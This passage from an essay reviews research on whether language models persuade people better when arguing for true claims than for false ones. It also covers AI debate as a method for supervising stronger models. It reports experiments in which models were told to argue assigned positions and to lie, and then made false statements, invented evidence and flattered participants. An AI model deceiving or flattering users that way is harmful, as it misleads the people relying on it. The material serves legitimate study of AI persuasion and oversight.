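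Study 4 also found a difference between what people believed and what they were willing to say in public. Before and after the conversation, each participant wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of participants who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, each increased the share who would post in its favour by only about 9 points, and those increases could be due to chance. The participants knew the posts were imaginary. Still, people may need less persuasion to entertain a conspiracy theory privately than to endorse it publicly, where being wrong is embarrassing.

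### Questions with known answers

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and in these experiments the false side nearly always claimed there was a secret plot. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One was whether a helium balloon in an accelerating car moves forwards or backwards relative to the car (it moves forwards). Another was whether two flips of a biased coin can produce a fair 50:50 decision (they can). People who tried the questions beforehand got 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing.

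In each of four experiments, participants answered all the questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and that it could lie. They counted the adviser as successful if the participant chose its answer afterwards. To measure the truth advantage, they pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and the truth of its answer didn't depend on how often it had been right before. The models succeeded 81 per cent of the time when their assigned answer was true and 71 per cent of the time when it was false. Being persuaded therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.14 in favour of the model's answer, which is not much better than the faulty smoke alarm's ratio.

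The advantage depended heavily on how confident the participant was beforehand. The confidence scale ran from 0 to 100 per cent, with 0 meaning that the participant had no idea, so 50 per cent is halfway to certainty and not a coin toss. The researchers' statistical model gives these estimates:

- At 50 per cent confidence, a model persuaded 83 per cent of people who were initially wrong to accept the truth, and 82 per cent of people who were initially right to accept a falsehood. The truth advantage was about 1 point.
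- At 90 per cent confidence, the figures were 77 and 60 per cent, so the advantage was about 17 points.

This may explain why Costello and colleagues found no average advantage, since they deliberately recruited people who were unsure. The truth advantage in the second set of figures comes mainly from people who were already right and were harder to talk out of it, though the models still persuaded most of them. Participants' confidence was also a poor sign that they were right. They gave only 21 per cent of their first answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong.

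The advantage also seems to depend on conversation. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a one-line hint, such as "The correct answer is: Backwards". Among people who didn't learn whether their answers were right, models that held a conversation on the early questions succeeded 81 per cent of the time with true answers and 48 per cent with false ones. The hints succeeded 25 per cent of the time with true answers and 32 per cent with false ones. If true answers had simply looked more plausible, true hints should also have succeeded more often than false ones. Something in the arguments, or in how well they held up to questions, must have made the difference. This mildly supports the philosophers who connect justification with answering challenges, because the hints gave people no argument to challenge.

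However, some truths were harder to defend than their denials. For example, the repeating decimal 0.999… equals 1, but models were more successful when they argued that it doesn't. The false answer matches the intuition that 0.999… must fall slightly short of 1, whereas explaining the true answer requires some mathematics. On most questions, models argued the true side more successfully, but the size of this advantage varied widely, so the 10-point average doesn't reliably predict it for any particular question.

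In Experiment 4, people argued the two sides less evenly than GPT-5 did. Some of the advisers were other participants, whom the researchers also assigned an answer. They succeeded 65 per cent of the time with true answers and 33 per cent with false ones, compared with 78 and 63 per cent for GPT-5. The difference between these two gaps could be due to chance, and the human advisers often knew little about the question. But it fits an old worry about sophists, that a more skilful arguer's success depends less on being right.

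### Detecting a false argument and discounting its source

In these conversations, the models' arguments for true and false claims differed far more than their effects on listeners did. According to Jones and colleagues, models made false statements in 94 per cent of conversations when defending a falsehood and in only 7 per cent when defending a truth. If a listener could reliably spot false statements, finding one would count against the model's answer with a likelihood ratio of about 13, but being persuaded by the model had a ratio of only 1.14. Most of the information that could have distinguished defences of truths from defences of falsehoods didn't affect what people believed.

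The models also used mathematics and general principles more often when defending the truth. When defending a falsehood, they more often acknowledged the participant's point of view before contradicting it. Flattery was associated with success even when it came in the model's first message, before the participant had been persuaded. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so this doesn't prove that it worked, but it is a sign of persuasiveness unrelated to whether the argument is sound.

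A false statement in an argument doesn't always mean that the conclusion is false. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 occasionally made false statements when defending the truth, and nearly half of these cases concerned whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were the same size. GPT-5 repeatedly got the height of Mount Everest wrong at that scale, giving figures such as 0.15 mm when the right one is about 0.04 mm. The argument was unsound, but the researchers counted its conclusion as correct. Human advisers defended true answers with false statements much more often, in 35 per cent of conversations, including one in which the adviser claimed that Everest is less than a mile tall.

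Jones and colleagues tested whether listeners who can't judge the arguments can at least learn which advisers to ignore. They had some models argue for the right answer in the first four conversations and others argue for the wrong one. In Experiment 1, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. By the fifth, a model that had always been right persuaded participants 95 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 61 per cent of the time. Experiment 2 was the same except that participants weren't told the answers, and the rates were 90 and 89 per cent.

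The fifth question in Experiments 1 and 2 was one the participant had been very unsure about. In Experiment 3, the researchers instead chose the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and had the model argue for the wrong answer. They also randomly chose who would get feedback, which removed the worry that the people in the first two experiments differed in some other way. With feedback, 67 per cent of people gave up their correct answer when the model had a perfect record, and 21 per cent did when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent. That difference could be due to chance, but people who got no feedback showed no sign of having learned to distrust the unreliable model.

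This is puzzling, because people without feedback had often resisted the unreliable model's false claims in earlier conversations. In Experiment 2, they also said afterwards that the reliable model had been wrong less often. They apparently noticed that some of the unreliable model's arguments were bad but did not conclude that they should be wary of the next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to decide that the adviser was unreliable. In everyday life, people who ask a model about history or politics seldom get feedback on its answers either.

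The experiments have limits. Most participants were American undergraduates, they got no reward for being right, and all five conversations took place in one session. GPT-4.5, the model in Experiments 1 to 3, wrote messages of no more than 300 characters, which is too short for a careful proof. People with more time, or more reason to care about the answer, might have noticed more of the false statements.

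### When a model concedes

Sometimes a model gave up and admitted that its assigned position was wrong. Jones and colleagues found that models conceded in 8.0 per cent of conversations in which they defended a falsehood, but in only 1 of the 1,467 in which they defended a truth. For someone who doesn't know the answer and sees a model concede, the likelihood ratio is:

P(concession, if the position is false) ÷ P(concession, if the position is true) = 0.080 ÷ (1 ÷ 1,467) ≈ 117

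Models held out in 92.0 per cent of conversations when wrong and 99.9 per cent when right. If the listener initially thought the position equally likely to be true or false, a concession would raise the probability that it is false to about 99 per cent, so by this measure the two defences were extremely uneven. But holding out is almost no evidence that the position is true, since it lowers the probability that it is false from 50 to only about 48 per cent.

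The ratio of 117 is also very imprecise, because models conceded only once when defending the truth. Three such concessions would have made the ratio 39. One question accounted for 48 per cent of all concessions. It asked when a jar would be half full if a sourdough starter doubles every day and fills the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9. Models that had to argue for day 5 conceded 54 per cent of the time, since a starter that fills half the jar on day 5 would fill all of it on day 6. Leaving this question out would reduce the ratio to very roughly 60. No model conceded on 11 of the 30 questions.

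Newer models may not give this signal at all. GPT-5 didn't concede in any of its 702 conversations in Experiment 4, so a listener couldn't use its failure to concede to judge whether its claim was true. The researchers had revised the question set for that experiment, and removing six questions, including the sourdough one, made concessions less likely. But GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6 per cent of conversations in which it defended falsehoods on the remaining questions, so the change of model probably mattered too. GPT-5 seems to have followed its instructions more strictly.

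In Lehrer's game, the claimant concedes when he or she has no answer left to an objection. Some of the models' concessions look more like failures to follow the instructions than defeats of this kind. About a fifth came in the model's first message, before any real debate, and in 14 of 119 cases the model corrected a participant who already agreed with it. Objections may still have played a part, since concessions were more common when the participant initially disagreed with a false position (11.0 per cent) than when he or she agreed with it (2.6 per cent). The researchers also counted the conversations in which a model failed to argue for its assigned position, only about 30 per cent of which included an open concession. They found such failures in 5.4 per cent of conversations about falsehoods and 1.5 per cent of those about truths, a ratio of only 3.6.

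Models admitted they were wrong in only 12 of the 677 conversations that the researchers used to measure the truth advantage. A model that concedes rarely persuades anyone, so these concessions could explain some of the advantage. Without those conversations, the models succeeded 81 per cent of the time with true answers and 73 per cent with false ones, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance. Jones and colleagues treat this difference as a lower bound, because participants who understood the question well may have caused some of the concessions, in which case leaving those conversations out also removes some of the cases where the truth made a difference.

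In all of these results, the researchers knew which positions were true. The true answer was also the one the model would normally give, so the results don't separate the effect of a position being true from the effect of the model agreeing with it.

### Even-handedness in politics

Whether the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare depends partly on facts, such as how many people have insurance, and partly on what people want from a healthcare system, so researchers have no agreed answer to grade a model against. On questions like this, developers often try to make their models argue both sides equally well, because people who disagree about politics use the same chatbot. A model that wrote a strong essay for one party and a weak one for the other would help some users more than others, and might influence an election.

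Anthropic says it wants Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Fortune (2025) reported that the company announced its work on neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". That pressure gave Anthropic a practical reason to publish a test on which its own models do well, though it doesn't make even-handedness a bad goal.

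In the test, an automated grader compares a model's replies to pairs of opposite requests, like the two about the Act. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the test measures how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. According to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, two Claude models scored 95 and 94 per cent for even-handedness in November 2025, compared with 89 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 per cent for Meta's Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores mainly illustrate the method.

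The scores also depend on what the grader counts as even-handed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the main grading, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded 250 of the prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair as even-handed when one of the replies sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. For example, a model might politely write a full essay arguing that the Act strengthens healthcare, but answer the opposite request with only a polite remark that people have different views, without defending the position. Axios notes that Anthropic itself admits there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

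Even a perfect score wouldn't show which side is right, because the grader compares the two replies with each other and not with the facts. A model that wrote equally detailed and engaged essays arguing that 91 is prime and that it isn't could get full marks. Equally detailed and engaged replies can also differ in accuracy. GPT-4o tried almost equally often to promote and debunk conspiracy theories, and was about equally persuasive, but a much larger share of its claims in favour of them were false. A grader that didn't check the claims could have missed this.

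Even-handedness is not always desirable. GPT-5.2 readily argued against conspiracy theories and mostly wouldn't argue for them, which is very unfair by the standard of the paired requests, but few people would call it a fault. Many political questions also contain factual ones. If one user asks a model to argue that the Act increased the number of people with insurance, and another asks it to argue that the Act reduced it, a model with good evidence should probably not write two equally convincing essays. The more a pair of requests concerns facts rather than values, the less clear it is that a high score is desirable.

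Costello and colleagues cite *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a 2025 *Nature* paper by Lin and colleagues, as evidence that conversations with a model can change people's support for presidential candidates. Experiments with rival candidates can show whether a model is equally persuasive for each, but a preference for a candidate isn't true or false in the way that an answer about a helium balloon is. If a model raised support for each of two candidates by the same amount, this would show that voters could be moved in either direction, but not that the candidates were equally good or that the model had told the truth equally often about both. To find out whether it had, somebody would have to check what it said about their records.

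## What is learned when both sides are put side by side

The obvious remedy for a one-sided essay about the bypass is to ask for the opposing essay too. In the earlier example, a strong defence had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 on its own and 6 when paired with a weak opposing defence, so a reader can in principle learn much more from the pair. How much the reader learns in practice depends heavily on whether the advocates can make things up and whether the reader can tell when they do.

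### Advocates who can withhold facts but not invent them

Economists studied this problem long before language models existed. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assumed that the information is verifiable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that in models of this kind, people "can withhold information but not lie".

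Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition. For example, if a house buyer knows that the seller has a damp survey but won't show it, the buyer can assume the result was bad. A seller with a mediocre result has a reason to show it, since the buyer would otherwise assume something worse. But this reasoning only works if the buyer knows that the survey exists and what the seller wants. Competition between interested parties isn't generally enough for a less informed or less sophisticated buyer, but it can make up for the buyer's ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

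The biased coin from the earlier discussion of clever arguers, where each head doubles the odds of a bias towards heads and each tail halves them, shows why opposed interests help. Suppose ten tosses produced six heads and four tails. An advocate for a bias towards heads reports the six heads and doesn't mention the tails. A listener who took this report at face value would put the odds at 2⁶, or 64 to 1. But an opposing advocate will report the four tails, so between them they reveal every toss:

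odds of a bias towards heads = 2⁶ ÷ 2⁴ = 4 to 1

The listener reached the right answer, a probability of 80 per cent, without needing to know anything about how advocates choose their facts.

If the advocates can invent tosses, one can claim ten heads and the other ten tails, so the odds are 2¹⁰ ÷ 2¹⁰, or 1 to 1, however the coin landed. The assumption that evidence is verifiable fails when a language model argues both sides for a reader who doesn't check. GPT-4o did invent evidence in the conspiracy experiments when its instructions allowed it to.

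A limit on length can also hide information, even if both advocates are honest. If each may report only three of the ten tosses, about 70 per cent of the time one will report three heads and the other three tails, and the listener will learn very little. Two 500-word essays on a subject with thousands of relevant facts are likely to have the same problem.

### When lying has a cost

Lying is usually possible but has drawbacks for the liar. A lobbyist may spend time making a false report look convincing, and may lose credibility if someone exposes it. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) models two equally informed people who want opposite decisions. Each reports to a decision-maker and incurs a penalty that grows with the size of any misrepresentation.

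Suppose a council will build a bypass if its net benefit is above zero. Suppose also that each advocate gains 9 if he gets the decision he wants, and that the penalty for a lie is the square of its distance from the truth. Neither would misstate the benefit by more than 3, because the penalty would exceed 9. If the true benefit is 5, the opponent would need to report a figure below zero to make the bypass look like a bad idea. His penalty would be more than 25, so he has no reason to try. If the true benefit is 1, he could report −1 for a penalty of only 4, so lying may be worthwhile.

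Vaccari finds that both advocates always tell the truth when the facts favour one decision strongly enough. In closer cases, they sometimes lie. If their reports recommend different decisions, the decision-maker knows that at least one of them is lying, and can only conclude that the truth is somewhere between the two reports. So comparing the two sides works best when a mistake would do the most harm, and less well when the two options are nearly equal.

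Vaccari also compares adversarial courts, which rely on the opposing parties for information, with inquisitorial courts, which investigate the case themselves. The economist Hyun Song Shin had shown that the adversarial procedure is always better if information is fully verifiable. Vaccari shows that the inquisitorial procedure may be better if it isn't. This gives a reader with two doubtful essays a reason to look up the traffic figures instead of asking for a third essay.

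Lying to a reader who never checks carries little risk for a chatbot, but the rules of a comparison can make it riskier. In a mathematics experiment by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge reads a warning that a debater might cite results that don't exist, and must mark a solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without proving it. This rule keeps debaters from gaining by inventing such a result, but it also penalizes those who cite a real one without proof.

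### Debates about a text the judge can't see

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a judge decides between them, to help people supervise systems that know more than they do. The proposal relies on the premise that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one, which resembles Aristotle's claim that truth is easier to argue for. Researchers call this arrangement debate and usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

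In some of the most encouraging experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters, and judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. After a debate, human judges answered 88 per cent of questions about the hidden text correctly and model judges 76 per cent, compared with 60 and 48 per cent without any help.

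Hiding the text gives the debaters something to contribute, because a judge who hasn't read a story can't know how it ends. The rules also make some of the debaters' evidence verifiable. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, the judge can't see the background text, but tags mark the quotations that come from it. A debater can leave out an awkward passage but can't pass off an invented quotation. This is close to the situation Milgrom and Roberts described, in which each party has a reason to reveal what the other conceals. Michael and colleagues' consultancies had no opponent to quote the relevant evidence, and according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' mistakes occurred because the consultant obscured it.

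These results are therefore weaker evidence about questions where the judge can already see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that part of the benefit came from finding evidence for the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Debate still did better than consultancy with a randomly assigned answer, but without a hidden text it didn't consistently do better than the judge answering alone.

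The comparison with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. If researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50 per cent of the time. The same judge will be right 85 per cent of the time if the consultant picks its own answer and is correct that often. Part of debate's advantage may therefore come from forcing the consultant to defend answers it would otherwise reject. For an essay written on demand, though, consultancy with assigned answers is the more relevant comparison, because the user chooses the side.

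### Human judges without a hidden text

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without hiding a text from the judge. Their five experiments with people had 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. In one pair of statements about supersonic aircraft, the true one was that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

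Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, giving each three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between the two statements before and after the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant increase. In a separate group, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a consultancy, in which only one side was defended. That change could easily be due to chance, but consultancy did increase people's confidence.

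The difference between debate and consultancy is less certain than these figures suggest. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. If the debate had just confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to about 50 per cent, and that rise would account for more than half of the observed gain. After debate, 53 of 92 people answered correctly, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy. With groups of that size, chance alone would produce a gap this large in final accuracy roughly one time in four.

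Other results in the paper make it more plausible that the participants learned something. In a larger pool that also included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3 per cent chose the true statement after reading the debate. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75 per cent were right, although only 27.6 per cent of the pool was that confident. When the researchers asked some people about a different statement on the same general subject, 58.4 per cent were right after the debate, compared with 50.6 per cent before, but this difference could be due to chance.

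Combining several people's judgements helped more. When the researchers pooled participants' answers by majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Group discussion after the debate added almost nothing, which suggests that much of the benefit came from reading the two cases and judging them independently.

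### Model judges and what they already believed

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with language models as judges, and the results varied widely. The table shows how often some of the models chose the true statement when the researchers didn't first give them a belief about the subject:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
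| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement in GPT-5.2 and the decline in Gemma, a small model, were statistically significant, though the decline in Claude Sonnet 4 came close (p = .068). Claude's accuracy also fell after a consultancy, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent. The larger models' training probably covered most of the relevant facts, so the debaters could add little information but could still lead the models to wrong answers.

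In other experiments, the researchers instructed the judges to start with a true or false belief about the general subject. This produced a revealing difference between debate and consultancy for Claude Sonnet 4:

- **After a consultancy**, judges who started with the true belief fell from 92 to 75 per cent correct, while those who started with the false belief rose from 11 to 21 per cent.
- **After a debate**, judges who started with the true belief rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent correct, while those who started with the false belief fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent.

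Consultancy moved both groups away from their starting beliefs, as expected if a lone defence is persuasive whether or not it is true. Debate moved them slightly further towards what they already believed. Perhaps the two defences largely cancelled out, and each judge agreed more with the one that fitted its existing belief. Comparing defences in this way can keep a well-informed judge from being misled, but it also makes a badly informed judge less likely to accept a good defence.

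Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent when it started with a false belief, so model judges don't always become more entrenched. The instructions told judges to answer from their assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. Some of the apparent entrenchment may therefore come from how a model interpreted those instructions.

### Whether the judge checks the arguments

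Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when adding a critic helps. They used programming problems and abstract visual puzzles with checkable answers. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Nobody assigned the critic a side, so this was closer to asking for a second opinion than to asking for a defence on demand.

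The researchers didn't measure success by simple accuracy. If 74 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything will be 74 per cent accurate without catching a single mistake. They used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. On this measure, adding a critic helped three of the five pairs of models:

| Stronger model | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
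|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on the judge's prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The stronger model was better than the judge at *solving* the problems in all five pairs, so that advantage alone wasn't enough for a pair to succeed. The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the successful pairs, the judge worked through the problem itself in at least 91 per cent of the correct post-debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. The smaller gpt-oss model did so in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per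 cent with one. It apparently summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

Samuel Johnson's distinction between argument and testimony applies well to these judges. Elasky and colleagues say that a successful judge treats a criticism as a claim to verify, while an unsuccessful one treats it as testimony. When the critic points to an input that makes a program fail, the judge can run the program on that input, no matter who suggested it. A judge that only notes the critic's disagreement has to rely on the critic's ability, which in the unsuccessful pairs was no greater than its own.

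Adding a second independent consultant didn't produce the same benefit on the programming problems. It gave the judge more advocacy but no separate check on the solution. More surprisingly, replies to the criticism didn't help either. The opening criticism gave the judge essentially the whole benefit, and later rounds of argument didn't change it. This is slightly awkward for philosophers who connect justification with answering challenges. But a valid counterexample shows that a program is wrong, and no reply can change that. On a question about history or policy, a reply could matter much more.

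Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers say their condition doesn't transfer directly to debates with assigned positions. Carro and colleagues think their own weak results with Claude Sonnet 4 suggest a similar limit for assigned positions and factual claims. That is plausible, but they didn't deliberately vary how much more the debaters knew than the judge.

### Whether the better case or the better advocate wins

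A judge could read both sides carefully and still decide for whichever advocate writes better. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested for this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*. They took 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They had several models of differing ability write arguments for each side, then gave some of the arguments and a summary of the facts to other models acting as judges.

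The facts and the law stay the same while the advocates change, so any systematic change in the verdict must come from the advocacy. Suppose a model judge finds for a tenant in 80 per cent of trials when the tenant has the better advocate, and in 30 per cent when the landlord does. Switching the advocates then changes the tenant's success rate by 50 percentage points. If the figures in another case were 92 and 88 per cent, the verdict would depend mostly on the facts and law, or on a bias the judge had before reading the arguments.

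A smaller difference isn't always better. Suttle and Lillis say that a fair judge must be open to persuasion, and that one who ignores both advocates hasn't really given them a hearing. A better advocate may also find a relevant precedent that a worse one misses, and the judge should respond to it. The researchers therefore also examined how much persuasion depends on an argument's legal content and how much on its rhetorical form. A judge learns from the comparison if it changes its verdict because of a new precedent, but not if it does so because the same precedent is worded more elegantly.

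The test used difficult cases because advocacy should matter most where competent lawyers disagree. But such cases have no agreed right answer, so the test can't show how often the better argument leads a judge to the truth. To find that out, a researcher would need to vary the advocates' ability on questions with known answers.

### Making one model justify each answer

A user can also make one model compare its own defences. Jung and colleagues' *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) does this for true-or-false questions by treating each explanation as unreliable and looking for the answer that best fits the explanations as a whole.

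Suppose the claim is "The Moon is visible only at night". The method works roughly like this:

1. **Ask for reasons on both sides.** The software asks the model to complete "True, because" and "False, because". For true, it might write that the Moon is too faint to see against a bright sky (A). For false, it might write that people often see the Moon in the afternoon (B).
2. **Test each reason separately.** The software asks the model whether B is true, and then whether the denial of B is true. If the model accepts B and rejects its denial, it is consistent about B. If it accepts both, the software asks for reasons for and against B, and repeats the test on those.
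3. **Give the reasons weights.** A reason gets more weight if the model distinguishes more sharply between the reason and its denial. Suppose B gets 0.9 and A gets 0.3.
4. **Find the conflicts.** Another model identifies which statements support or contradict each other. Here A supports the claim, and B contradicts both the claim and A.
5. **Choose the most consistent answer.** The software looks for the combination of true and false labels that preserves as much total weight as possible. Calling the claim false means rejecting A, which costs 0.3. Calling it true means rejecting B, which costs 0.9. The answer is therefore "false".

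The second step matters most for a defence on demand, because when the software asks the model whether a reason is true, the prompt no longer tells it which side to argue. The model may then reject something it has just written. Jung and colleagues reported up to 20 per cent better accuracy than other prompting methods on sets of common-sense questions, using a model that is now very old.

But the method can only find the answer that best fits what the model already accepts. If the model's training data repeated a myth about the Moon often enough, the model might accept the myth, reject its denial and give the wrong answer with a high weight. Philosophers have long made a similar objection to coherentism, that beliefs can support one another and all be false.

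*Think Twice Before Trusting* (2024), by Li and colleagues, applies a simpler comparison to overconfidence. Models tend to overestimate how likely their own answers are to be right. Li and colleagues therefore have the model justify each candidate answer, and then assess its original answer with all of those justifications in view. Suppose a model gives one answer 80 per cent confidence after defending only that answer, and would give the alternative 60 per cent after defending only the alternative. If the answers exclude each other, these figures can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100 per cent. A model that has to consider the two answers together at least has an opportunity to detect the conflict.

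Neither method gives the model new information about the world. Both are most useful when a one-sided prompt would keep the model from using relevant knowledge it already has. A reader who knows little about the subject can benefit from this knowledge even if she can't judge the justifications herself, but she then has to trust the model's judgement of its own arguments.

### When a comparison is informative

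A comparison can reveal the truth only if the true side at least sometimes has the better case and the reader can recognise it. In the earlier bypass example, a reader who always recognised the stronger essay, and tossed a coin when the two were equal, was right 65 per cent of the time. If she can pick out the stronger essay only three times in four, her accuracy falls to 57.5 per cent. If she can't tell them apart at all, it falls to 50 per cent, however much they differ in strength.

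A reader comparing two opposing essays will do better if they contain things she can check. Marked quotations, traffic counts with a named source and inputs that make a program fail all limit what an advocate can invent. Each essay also needs enough room to mention the facts that hurt the other side. It helps if the second essay responds to the first, since two separate essays might never contradict each other. Judges can favour a side just for its position, so Carro and colleagues swapped the order of the arguments, and a reader can do the same by asking for the pair again in reverse.

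Points that both sides accept can be as useful as points they dispute. If an advocate against the bypass admits that traffic in the centre fell, this is evidence that it did, because he had a reason to deny it. In Vaccari's model, when two opposed advocates give the same report, the decision-maker can be sure that it is true. But that model assumes both advocates know the facts. When one language model writes both essays, they may agree because the model used the same wrong figure in both. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that a judge will almost always accept an answer on which two consultants agree, so the judge would usually accept a mistake they share. The reader can catch it only with a source other than the model, such as the town's traffic counts.

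## Arguing a side and holding a view

A reader who gets equally confident essays for and against the bypass may conclude that the model has no opinion. People seldom conclude this about a barrister who argues in one trial that fingerprints prove very little and in the next that they settle the matter. She still knows roughly how often fingerprint examiners make mistakes, and she may privately think her first client was guilty. A student assigned by coin toss to argue for the bypass may sign a petition against it the next day.

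The barrister and the student still have a view when nobody assigns them a side, and they know the difference between arguing for something and telling a friend that it is true. A pure advocate, by contrast, is an imaginary speaker who has only the side somebody gives him. Without one, he has no answer or repeats whatever his last client wanted.

### Sincere and performed assertion

A speaker who asserts something sincerely presents it as her own belief, whereas in a performed assertion she speaks for a side, in character or as part of an exercise, and her audience understands this. When a barrister tells the jury that her client was at home all evening, the jury knows that she is putting his case, but she would be lying if she told her husband the same thing over dinner without believing it.

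Companies that make language models rely on this difference. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay or role-play the user requested doesn't count as lying. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, makes an objective point of view the default but lets users ask for the case for a particular position. A model can therefore write both essays about the bypass without dishonesty. If the user then asks what it really thinks, the model should answer sincerely or openly decline to give an opinion.

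The shared understanding can break down if the user pastes one of the essays into a town newsletter, where readers take it for somebody's honest opinion. The understanding also seems to excuse one-sidedness but not invented facts, since a reader who knows that an essay is one-sided still expects the traffic counts in it to be real. Similarly, English barristers may argue a case they don't believe but must not knowingly mislead the court.

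These documents set out how a model should behave. A model could follow them perfectly and still have no settled view behind the performance.

### How well people keep the two apart

Arguing an assigned side affects even experienced debaters' opinions. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied international debating competitions, which assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), they report that debaters' beliefs about relevant facts moved towards the side they had to argue, and that they became more confident in that side. Random assignment makes this easy to interpret, because the two groups should have started with the same opinions on average. The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it persisted after an hour of argument with the other side and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger.

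A debater who spends her preparation time looking for reasons on one side will find more of them there. This can shift her away from her own opinion, but only if she had one, and a small shift leaves most of that opinion unchanged.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a magician's trick to reverse two of each person's answers. They then asked the participants to explain the answers now on the page. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of the reversals, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answer.

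The participants thought they were explaining their own opinions, so their assertions were sincere. A coherent and sincere defence is therefore not a reliable sign that the speaker already held the view. This is a difficulty for Leite, who thinks people can make something their reason by sincerely committing themselves to it. He could reply that the participants were rationalising, but a listener could not have told that from their answers.

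The effect is even stronger when people care less about the subject. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot replies and then justify their choices. Four times for each person, the next page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. They failed to report 91 per cent of these 200 swaps. According to Wu, people in the earlier work on moral attitudes noticed 33 to 50 per cent of the reversals at the time.

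One of Wu's participants chose a reply that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star by connecting the name with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other reply as specific and accurate, although it claimed that Lucifer is a planet. Some people may have noticed a swap and been too polite or too hurried to object. Nine participants reported no swap during the task but described the trick afterwards.

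### Models that choose their own side

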